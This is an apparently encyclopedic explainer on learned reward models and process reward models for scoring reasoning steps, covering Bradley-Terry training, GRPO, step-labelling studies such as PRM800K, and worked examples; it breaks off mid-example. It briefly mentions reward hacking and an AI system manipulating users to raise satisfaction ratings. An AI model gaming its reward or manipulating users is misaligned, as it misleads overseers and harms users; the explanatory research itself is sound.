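# Preference tuning and learned reward models as judges of reasoning steps

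## Reward models, preferences and step-by-step answers: the background

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models to assess qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or sound reasoning. People label a limited number of examples, the reward model learns to predict those labels, and its predictions are then used in place of human labels on outputs that no labeller has seen. Most reward models score a whole answer at once, but since about 2022 researchers have also built ones that score each line of a language model's reasoning separately.

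### The model that writes the solution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On hard questions it does better if it writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it commits to an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, puts a typical solution to a grade-school word problem at around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. To judge a text that long in detail, researchers split it into steps, usually lines or paragraphs, and judge each step separately. The problem together with all the steps written so far is called the prefix.

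The model that writes the solutions is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, a policy is the rule that picks the next action in a given situation. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind paper by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), treated each step as one action, so the policy reads the prefix and writes the next step.

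### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard reward model learns from comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is usually an easier job than giving each a mark out of ten. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that yields a single number, and adjust the whole thing until its numbers agree with the marked choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

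P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. In training, each comparison carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below. Lowering the total penalty pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

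As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula gives every answer a single hidden strength and treats people's choices as noisy readings of that strength. It assumes that the noise depends only on how far apart two answers are in strength. It also requires preferences to be consistent across pairs: if people pick a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, they must pick a over c 88% of the time. But the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to the textbook, points out that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and mix several dimensions that the score reduces to one. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) add that it is unclear why the formula should carry over to text, since it was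 developed around matching players in games and few answers in preference data are compared with more than a handful of others. They grant that it works in practice, as does Lambert.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score has no natural zero. A reward model can therefore learn to rank two solutions to a reasoning problem perfectly without its scores showing whether either is right, and if both are wrong, it still ranks one higher.

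### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N solutions to the same problem and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem and got better results when they added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and then kept the best-scoring solution that reached it. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, but it takes more computing time because the policy must write N solutions to each problem instead of one.

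Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the loop Lambert describes, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the original model.

In a popular variant called GRPO, the policy writes a group of solutions to one problem. Each solution's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four solutions earns 1 and the others 0, the successful one gets a weight of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in a solution gets that solution's weight, whatever the token contributed, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter texts. When the reward comes from a learned model, the policy may also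 raise its score without getting any better, which is called reward hacking.

### A right answer from wrong steps

In mathematics, a developer can do without a reward model if the correct answer is on file, because a program can compare it with the model's final answer. But this comparison can miss errors in the reasoning, as in a problem from Uesato and colleagues. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The policy multiplied three by two and correctly got six masks a day. Then it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave 12 as its final answer, which is correct.

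A solution like this has a trace error, which means at least one wrong step on the way to a right final answer. Uesato and colleagues call the example "lemon-picked" because they chose it for being bad, but human raters found wrong steps behind roughly a fifth of that model's right answers, though they disagreed a good deal among themselves. In training, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was then trained to imitate all those that ended in the right number. A solution that says there are two days in a day passes that filter and becomes an example for the next round. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have caught the error either, since 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are both true.

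Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer may not matter to someone who only wants the number, but it should matter to a student who reads the solution to learn from it. Uesato and colleagues note that a teacher can easily filter out bad solutions that end in wrong answers, but not bad solutions that end in right ones. They also expect the problem to be milder in mathematics than in other fields, because a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings from them.

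### Outcome and process reward models

Uesato and colleagues trained reward models on two sorts of label. In both cases the reward model reads a solution and, after each step, predicts "correct" or "incorrect". For an outcome reward model (ORM), the label after every step records whether the final answer came out right. For a process reward model (PRM), the label records whether the steps so far are right. On the face-mask solution the labels come apart:

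| Step | ORM label | PRM label |
|---|---|---|
| Three outings, two masks each: 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The final answer is labeled "incorrect" in the PRM column because each label covers everything up to that point, so every step after a wrong one is also labeled "incorrect".

An ORM has learned from past cases to estimate how likely a solution is to be right. Unlike the program that compares answers, it doesn't need the correct answer to the problem it is judging. The literature uses the term loosely, and Lambert attributes some of the confusion to researchers who train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of one right and one wrong solution and call that an ORM too. The term PRM is also used loosely. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) distinguishes PRMs that look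 for errors in a step from PRMs that estimate whether the policy can still complete the prefix correctly. A step can score well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Why the judge has to be a learned one

There are too many steps for people to judge them all. Uesato and colleagues collected human labels on 1,560 solutions for their PRM, nearly 10,000 steps in all. But even in their modest experiment on grade-school maths, generating 96 solutions to each of some 7,100 training problems produces about 680,000 solutions per round of training. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling every step takes several times the work of labelling final answers. On tasks near or beyond the limit of expert ability, human judges may also need a model's help to find the errors,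 according to Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

An ordinary program cannot judge the steps either. It can compare two numbers or run code against tests, but it cannot tell whether an arbitrary English sentence in the middle of an argument is true and follows from what came before, which is why Uesato and colleagues turned to human labels. (Steps in a formal proof language are an exception, but most chains of thought are in ordinary prose.) A learned judge trained on a few thousand labelled steps can score millions of unlabelled ones, but it makes mistakes of its own. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking.

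### Where practice stands in 2026

That cost helps explain why most training for reasoning now relies on checked final answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the model's final answer with the one on file and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for code, it runs tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first big successes, and by Lambert's account the whole industry soon made this kind of training a priority, mostly without a learned reward model for mathematics and code. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant paradigm for post-training large reasoning models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, explains that a program gives the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. It advises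 making the task checkable if at all possible.

Solutions often can't be checked against a known answer or test. In an August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues point out that every new task needs its own answer or test, that these are expensive in expert fields, and that open-ended work may have several good answers. Even where a check exists, the result may reveal little about where a long solution failed. Learned scores are therefore still used as a supplement. Yang and colleagues find them used for partial credit, for reasoning about images, and for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. For such proofs, DeepSeekMath V2 uses a learned verifier that assesses correctness, completeness and rigour.

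Process reward models (PRMs) are also used to train agents, which are models that act over many turns by browsing, calling tools or writing code. The case for step scores looks strongest here, because an agent's run can last 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens. Zhang observes that if the only reward comes at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Of the 56 main methods for dividing up credit that Zhang collected, 31 deal wholly or partly with agents and 21 with reasoning alone. Not all of these methods use a PRM, but all are meant to identify which parts of a run deserve credit, which a single final reward can't do.

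Researchers who combine step scores with answer checks tend to limit the scores' influence. Posterior GRPO, a method for code in Yang and colleagues' survey, gives a bonus for good reasoning only if the final program is correct. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores to rank wrong solutions against one another, but centres the bonuses so that fluent wrong solutions gain nothing as a group.

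The report on the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a typical mixture of reward sources. Its developers use rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, they use a reward model that reasons before it compares a response with a fixed reference. This reward model could prefer the right response through flawed logic. The developers added another verifier to cut the reward model's own training reward whenever this happened, and results improved by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark they tried.

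## What makes a reasoning step good: validity, progress and chance of success

A process reward model that looks for errors and one that estimates the policy's chances can disagree completely about the same line of reasoning, and a very small problem is enough to show it. What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers? The numbers run from 1 to 19 and add up to 100. A solution might open with any of these steps:

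- "Pair them up: 1 + 19, 3 + 17, 5 + 15, 7 + 13 and 9 + 11 make five 20s."
- "19 is prime."
- "The average is 10, because there are ten numbers."
- "The first n odd numbers add up to n²."
- "The tenth odd number is 21, no, 19."

### Validity, value and progress

A step is valid if what it says is true and follows from the prefix. Equivalently, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The third opening is invalid even though its conclusion is true. The ten numbers do average 10, but not because there are ten of them (the first ten even numbers average 11). Since the prefix includes the problem, a step that misreads the problem is also invalid. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) treats misreadings as a separate fault, a lack of groundedness.

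Value is the probability that a given policy, continuing from a prefix, reaches the right final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines step quality as this probability, rather than judging the step in isolation, because a PRM has to score a partial solution before the rest is known. The probability is hard to interpret without knowing the policy, because the same partial solution may be nearly certain to succeed with one model and very unlikely to with another.

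Progress is how much a step advances the solution. One way to measure it, which Lee and Hockenmaier describe, is to check whether the step belongs to a known correct solution. But if the solution on file pairs the odd numbers up, then quoting the n² formula earns nothing, although it gets to the answer faster. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure a change in value instead:

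progress of a step = value after the step − value before it

Prefix correctness, the standard behind the PRM labels in the face-mask example, asks whether any step so far contains an error.

The table uses two hypothetical solvers. The weak one adds the numbers one at a time and gets the answer 100 in 60% of attempts, and the strong one gets it in 99%. All the percentages are made up for illustration.

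| Opening step | Validity | Prefix correct? | Value, weak solver | Value, strong solver | Progress, weak solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 20s | valid | yes | 95% | 99% | +35 points |
| 19 is prime | valid | yes | 60% | 99% | 0 |
| Average is 10 because there are ten numbers | invalid (true conclusion, bad reason) | no | 90% | 99% | +30 points |
| The n² formula | true, but valid only if it needs no proof here | same condition | 95% | 99% | +35 points |
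| "21, no, 19" | invalid, then valid | no, if the slip counts | 65% | 99% | +5 points |

The bad reason makes far more progress than the valid remark about 19, because a solver that believes the average is 10 only has to multiply by ten. A true and relevant step can also lower the chance of success for some solvers. For example, a solver that is given the n² formula but takes n to be the last number in the list will compute 19² = 361.

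Real solutions can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier report invalid reasoning in as many as 51.8% of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, a test set in which people marked the first error in each solution. The highest rate was on olympiad-level problems. Estimates of a step's value can also depend on the model used. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models complete the same 1,000 solutions from every step, and labelled each step by whether the completions succeeded. The two models' labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often on longer solutions.

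Value also combines the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. A rule that approves every step with a value above zero approves both, and a rule that keeps the step with the highest value selects the second. Only the change in value shows that the first step helped and the second hurt.

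But a step's change in value still depends on the policy used to measure it. The strong solver in the table succeeds 99% of the time whatever the opening step, so measured with that solver, no step makes any progress, and "19 is prime" scores the same as the pairing. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend measuring progress with a separate policy, called a prover, that is neither too weak nor too capable. Suppose the prover is the original policy with K attempts and a perfect check on the final answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the step that takes p from 10% to 50%, a prover with four attempts goes from 34% to 94%, which is an even bigger jump. A prover with 32 attempts goes from 97% to almost 100%, a gain of only about 3 percentage points.

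Setlur and colleagues argue that step scores should reward progress rather than mathematical correctness, since a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Such scores suit users who want only the answer, but not students who learn from the steps.

### Why everything after the first error counts as wrong

Much research on process reward models (PRMs) labels every step after an error as wrong, so the position of the first error determines all of a solution's labels.

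Jia and colleagues adopt this rule because later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness "ill-defined". Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do the same because the meaning of a step's correctness may become ambiguous after the first error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, also used labels only up to the first incorrect step. They point out that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so recording where it is takes people little extra work. The rule also kept their comparison with outcome labels fair, because both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.

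The rule suits proofs and calculations, where one false step can invalidate every step that depends on it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains what this means for training. A developer with a valid-or-invalid label for each step can try to raise either the expected number of valid steps or the probability that all of them are valid. Suppose every solution has ten steps. One policy makes exactly one error in each solution, while another makes no errors on 80% of problems and gets every step wrong on the rest. The first averages nine valid steps per solution and the second averages eight, but only the second ever produces a fully valid solution.

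The drawback of prefix correctness is that it doesn't measure what a solver does after a mistake. A solver that notices and repairs the mistake gets the same labels as one that continues without correcting it.

### Where a step begins and ends

All of these notions assume that the solution is already divided into steps. The usual method is to split it at line breaks or blank lines, but Lee and Hockenmaier note that where a model puts those depends heavily on the format of its training data. Xiong and colleagues give an example from a small Qwen model's solution about complex numbers, where blank lines split one piece of reasoning into five chunks. The entire first chunk is "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which can't be judged true or false because it makes no claim.

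To fix this, they have a language model re-divide solutions into chunks according to written rules, then train the policy to mark its own boundaries. Each chunk should serve one purpose and follow one line of thought, and a new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to checking the answer. Yang, He and colleagues similarly replace all the line breaks with spaces and have a language model divide the text again.

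Larger steps are easier to understand, but their grades are less detailed. In the complex-number example, the re-cut chunk contains a correct expansion followed by a line that drops the −i, turning z − i + 2, with z = x + yi, into (x + 2) + yi. Splitting at blank lines gives one valid step and one invalid step, while splitting by purpose combines them into a single invalid step, so the valid line gets no credit. The split also matters for "the tenth odd number is 21, no, 19", which can be treated as one step that ends with the correct answer or as an error followed by a correction.

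Total progress depends less than the share of valid steps on how a solution is divided. If progress is the change in value for a fixed policy, the value after one step is the value before the next, so the changes add up to the same total however finely the solution is divided. But a model can raise its share of valid steps by spreading its correct algebra over more lines.

### How much justification a step owes

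The n² formula is true and gives 100 immediately. Whether quoting it is a valid step depends on what the solver may take for granted. Most mathematicians would accept it if the task is to find the sum, but a solver asked to prove the formula can't assume it. A pupil who has never seen the formula might reasonably ask where it came from.

Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish coherence from validity. A step is coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs. Their example is a solution that says to add 42 to 16 when no earlier line explains the 42. If the 42 can be derived from the problem, the step is valid, but the reader can't follow it. They describe judgements of coherence as inherently subjective and point out that Dalvi and colleagues marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in 2021, while Ott and colleagues marked it as unnecessary in 2023. Lee and Hockenmaier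 find no consensus on how much a solution may leave out.

Validity is even harder to judge when a step can be read charitably. The first n odd numbers always average n, so a reader who knows this could take "the average is 10, because there are ten numbers" as shorthand for a sound argument, as valid as using the n² formula. Read literally, the step is a mistake that happens to give the right number. A grader has only the step's text, which fits both readings.

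Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark such steps as neutral, which put off the decision about how to count them.

### Sound work on top of a mistake

Suppose the solver never corrects its mistake. It writes that the tenth odd number is 21, averages the first and last numbers to get (1 + 21) / 2 = 11, and multiplies by ten to get 110. The method works for evenly spaced numbers, and the arithmetic is correct. Is the averaging step wrong?

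The step passes if the question is whether it follows from the prefix, but fails if the question is whether the ten numbers average 11. Examiners who give marks for correct working after an early slip use the first question, and researchers who use prefix correctness in effect use the second. Classical logic gives the researchers some support, because anything follows from a contradiction. Once a prefix contains a claim that the rules of arithmetic refute, "follows from the prefix" no longer rules anything out. A grader who wants to credit sound work must set the contradiction aside and ask what would follow if the false claim were true. People do this easily for a single wrong number, but it is much harder when the error is a confused definition.

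Yang, He and colleagues wrote two rules for judging steps that come after an error. Under error propagation, a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error. So the averaging step above is incorrect, but "wait, the tenth odd number is 19" is correct, and the steps that follow it may be too.

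Yang, He and colleagues also tested whether existing PRMs could handle corrected mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions with right final answers, one with no errors and one in which the solver made errors and then fixed them, and measured how often each PRM judged the solution correct. The rate fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and from 79% to 27% for MathShepherd-PRM-7B. They conclude that these PRMs are less effective on reasoning with self-correction. That conclusion is fair if the user wants to know whether the solution ended up sound. But under prefix correctness, a PRM should reject a solution with an error in the middle, so part of the gap may reflect a different definition of correctness rather than a lack of skill.

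### Changes of mind in long chains of thought

Self-correction was a minor issue when solutions had seven steps. Reasoning models now produce thousands of words, including abandoned approaches, doubts about correct results, and checks of those results. Much of this text is neither true nor false. For example, "Let me try grouping them in threes" is a proposal, and "suppose the sum is even" is an assumption. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics were not designed for such text. A mistake followed by a proper correction will score badly on validity, because the two contradict each other, and on utility (their term for progress or value), because the mistake is unrelated to the final answer.

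Value-based labels have a different problem because they depend on what the policy does after the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes wrong steps that get a high score because the policy corrects itself later, and right steps that get a low score because the policy later makes a mistake. The better a policy is at catching its own mistakes, the less each one lowers the value. For example, the false step "The tenth odd number is 21" would barely lower the value for a model that always double-checks.

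Some researchers label the steps where a solver changes its mind. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) sorts steps into ordinary solution steps, steps that flag an error in the previous step, and fixed steps, which replace the faulty one. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) distinguishes backtracking from exploring several valid alternatives. "Wait, that's wrong" counts as backtracking, but comparing two workable methods does not, and neither does a "however" used without admitting an error. Counting these steps doesn't measure how good the reasoning is, since a careful solver and a confused one could both change their minds often.

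Jia and colleagues suggest a way to keep prefix correctness while allowing the solver to retract claims. They represent the solution as a graph in which each claim is a node with arrows to the claims derived from it. Retracting a claim deletes its node, and the grader judges only what remains, so "21, no, 19" leaves a graph with 19 in it and no error. A step is good if it lowers the probability that the remaining graph contains a mistake. The idea is attractive, but they present it as a conceptual extension and report no experiment on it. It also requires someone to work out which claims the solver is retracting, which is easy when the solver corrects one number but not when they write "hmm, that can't be right" after two pages of reasoning.

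### More labels per step

If a step can be true but idle, or false but productive, then one label will always hide something. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, built an early alternative called ReasonEval. Their model gives each step three probabilities, which add up to one: positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but no progress) and negative (incorrect). Two scores follow:

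validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

Suppose a model gives the step "19 is prime" a probability of 0.2 of being correct and useful, 0.7 of being correct but redundant, and 0.1 of being wrong. The step's validity is the probability that it is correct, 0.9, and its redundancy is 0.7. A solution's validity is the lowest validity among its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy among them.

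The validity score was more reliable than the redundancy score. Xia and colleagues measured how often a faulty step got a worse score than a sound one, where chance would give 50%. Their best models reached 92.8% for invalid steps but only 72.2% for redundant ones, which they attributed to the ambiguity of redundancy. The training labels may be another cause. They came from Lightman and colleagues' data, in which "neutral" covered subtly misleading steps as well as redundant ones. A PRM trained on labels inferred from final answers scored 53.0% on redundancy, barely above chance.

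*PRMBench* (2025), a test set for PRMs, also includes a prompt for scoring validity and redundancy separately, but on a scale from −1 to +1. A step can therefore be rated half right, which is impossible under a yes-or-no definition of validity.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, go up to five labels, which a model judge assigns in a fixed order of priority:

| Label | Meaning | Penalty weight | On the odd-numbers problem |
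|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | needless doubt about a correct step | 0.25 | "Wait, maybe 19 is only the ninth?" |
| Error | a mistake without explicit self-correction | 0.40 | "The tenth odd number is 21." |
| Redundant | repeats something already established | 0.20 | "So, again, the last number is 19." |
| Mechanical | correct, but mere execution | 0.05 | "5 × 20 = 100." |
| Useful | a real contribution to the solution | none | "Pair them up." |

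This is much more informative than marking a step right or wrong, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. "19 is prime" neither repeats nor executes anything, but it also contributes nothing, so it doesn't fit any of the labels well. "21, no, 19" isn't labelled an error if it is one step. If it is two, the definition doesn't specify whether a correction in the next step counts. Reversion can also be judged only in hindsight. A solver that stops to check its work can't know beforehand whether the check is needed, and "let me reconsider" is a fault if the earlier step was right, even though the same words would be useful after a wrong one.

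Developers who combine several labels into a single reward have to decide how much each one matters. Liu and colleagues score only solutions with correct final answers. They multiply the share of useful steps by (1 − weight × share) for each of the other four labels, and then by a factor that favours shorter solutions. Before the length factor, a ten-step solution with six useful steps, two mechanical, one redundant and one error scores 0.56. If the error were a correct mechanical step instead, the score would be 0.58, and if it were a useful step, 0.68. Although the error label has the heaviest penalty, in this example the score depends much more on whether a step is useful than on whether it is correct.

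Liu and colleagues checked their labels against people. Two experts with doctoral-level training sorted about 1,250 steps into useful and not useful, and agreed on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The judge's labels matched the experts' shared labels 88% of the time. These results suggest that the usefulness labels are reliable. But the experts received solutions that a model had already cut into steps, and they weren't asked to distinguish errors from reversions or repetitions, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree on the step boundaries or those finer categories.

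### A fact about the step, or a matter of standards?

One argument for treating correctness as a plain fact is that some steps are easy to check. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends testing validity mechanically wherever possible instead of asking whether a step seems plausible. Researchers can recompute the arithmetic, run a formal proof through a proof checker, or replay an agent's tool calls. 1 + 19 is 20 no matter who checks it. On this view, most of the disputes above are about conventions, such as where steps end and what to do after an error. Once people agree on those, a labeller who passes "the tenth odd number is 21" has made a mistake, not applied a different standard. The n² formula fits this view too, because an informal step is shorthand for a longer derivation that either exists or doesn't.

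If a step is valid whenever it can be derived from the problem and the rules of arithmetic, then any true statement in elementary arithmetic is a valid step. For a problem that asks for a sum equal to 100, a solution that consists entirely of "The answer is 100" would be valid. Excluding it requires a limit on how much a single step may skip, and the truth of the statement doesn't set that limit. A formal proof language does set one by listing the inferences it permits, but people chose that list. For ordinary prose, the limit depends on the reader and the purpose, so a textbook for twelve-year-olds and a research paper can both be correct while leaving out very different amounts.

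So truth seems to be a property of the step itself, while sufficient justification seems to depend on the standard applied to it. This affects how disagreements between annotators can be resolved. If two annotators disagree about whether 21 is the tenth odd number, one of them is wrong, and more care or a second opinion will probably fix it. If they disagree about whether the n² formula needs a proof, they may keep disagreeing, however careful they are, until someone tells them who the solution is for.

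## Step labels from human annotators

People who label reasoning steps need written instructions on what counts as a mistake. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) gave annotators such instructions in two early studies of mathematics. The instructions differ, so the labels from the two studies don't mean quite the same thing.

### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. Each annotator saw a problem, the human-written solution and a solution from the policy, and marked the first step in the policy's solution with a "major mistake", if there was one. The researchers derived all the PRM labels for that solution from this one mark.

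They defined a major mistake as a step that gives incorrect information, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. These are separate tests. On the odd-numbers problem, "19 is the largest prime below 30" is false, but a solver can ignore it and still get to 100. "Let's add up the odd numbers from 11 to 29 and give that as the answer" is a proposal, so it can't be false, but a solver who follows it has to undo it. The first test covers the truth part of validity. The second, like value, depends on what can follow the step, but it concerns whether the right answer is still reachable at all, not how often a particular policy reaches it. Neither test covers whether the step follows from the prefix. An annotator could reasonably pass "the average is 10, because there are ten numbers", since both halves are true and the step leads to 100.

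The annotation budget was small, so the researchers chose problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong and collected labels for three solutions to each. To qualify, annotators had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 candidates did. The researchers collected duplicate labels for a fifth of the training problems and discarded all the labels from four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. Removing these labels and the problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous cut the data by about 20%, leaving 1,560 solutions to train the PRM. When the researchers reviewed the four annotators' disagreements, they mostly found plain errors, so the filter probably removed bad labels rather than labels based on a less common standard.

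At first, annotators also wrote a corrected version of each bad step, but this didn't work. Some gave the result before the calculation, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. Others stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the policy had taken a different valid approach.

### What the labels bought

For the evaluation, the researchers collected duplicate labels on about 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems, five of which appear in the table. One of the two policies was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and the other was trained to imitate the human-written solutions. Each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

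| Policy's training | Who picks the solution | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |

Step labels account for only 0.9 points of the fall in trace error from 19.8% to 3.5%, a difference well within the noise. Switching to the imitation policy lowers trace error to 11.4%, and using an ORM to pick the solution lowers it to 4.4%. Only the last change, from the ORM to the PRM, uses the annotators' step labels. The imitation policy does rely on human reasoning, but it learns from solutions that people wrote, not from judgements of its own steps. The PRM's scores also helped the system decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores,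 its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

To understand why the ORM did so well without step labels, Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions after each step with both the human step labels and the outcome labels it was trained on. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Part of this gap is to be expected. If a solution goes wrong at its fourth step and ends in a wrong answer, the outcome labels mark the first three steps "incorrect" too, though nobody could tell from those steps that the answer would be wrong. But the researchers found much the same gap at the last step, when no later mistakes are possible. They suspect that the ORM learned to recognise correct steps because this is easier for it than working out the answer itself. They also caution that the result may be specific to mathematics.

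### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a much harder set of problems. Their labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers set aside the quality-control items and the steps that labellers couldn't complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had. The dataset is called PRM800K after those 800,000 labels.

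For the first 5% of the labels, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This procedure was cumbersome, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. For the rest, labellers read finished solutions and stopped at the first bad step. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds and chose again. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

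Labellers saw the correct final answer, to help them notice their own misunderstandings. They saw no reference solution because the researchers wanted to avoid biasing them towards one path. This seems wise, given how closely Uesato and colleagues' annotators had stuck to their reference solutions.

To qualify, labellers had to answer 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels (gold labels) at least 75% of the time, which is not a very high bar. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round, removed labellers whose work became too poor, and wrote teaching material on common mistakes.

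Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The paper describes neutral steps in two ways. In the main text, the neutral label indicates ambiguity, as when a step is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress.

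In the main text, neutral is the label for a step that raises doubts, while in the appendix it is the label for a sound step that makes no progress. "We want the sum of the first ten odd numbers" is positive by the main text because it is correct and reasonable, but neutral by the appendix because it only restates the problem. "The average is 10, because there are ten numbers" is arguably neutral by the main text because it is subtly misleading, but negative by the appendix because it is incorrect. At least some labels follow the appendix. In one solution from the released data, the labeller gave a neutral rating to an opening line that only restated the task.

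For finding right answers, the difference hardly mattered. The PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer. That figure counts neutral as positive and multiplies the step probabilities to get a score for the whole solution. Counting neutral as negative, or using the lowest step score instead of the product, gave between 77.4% and 77.8%. The entire spread is four problems out of 500. Someone who wants to know which steps are sound might care a great deal how neutral steps count, but this test can't tell them, because it only grades final answers. (The product also favours short solutions. Ten steps at 98% each score 0.82, and twenty such steps score 0.67.)

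The PRM clearly beat an ORM, unlike the PRM in Uesato and colleagues' study. On recent American school exams and mathematics contests that neither model could have seen, 72.9% of the solutions the PRM picked were right, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The two models were trained on different solutions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but step labels also did better in smaller experiments where the solutions were the same. Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their view, a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels works better.

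### A miscount that fooled the PRM

Lightman and colleagues also published some of the PRM's failures. One involves a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

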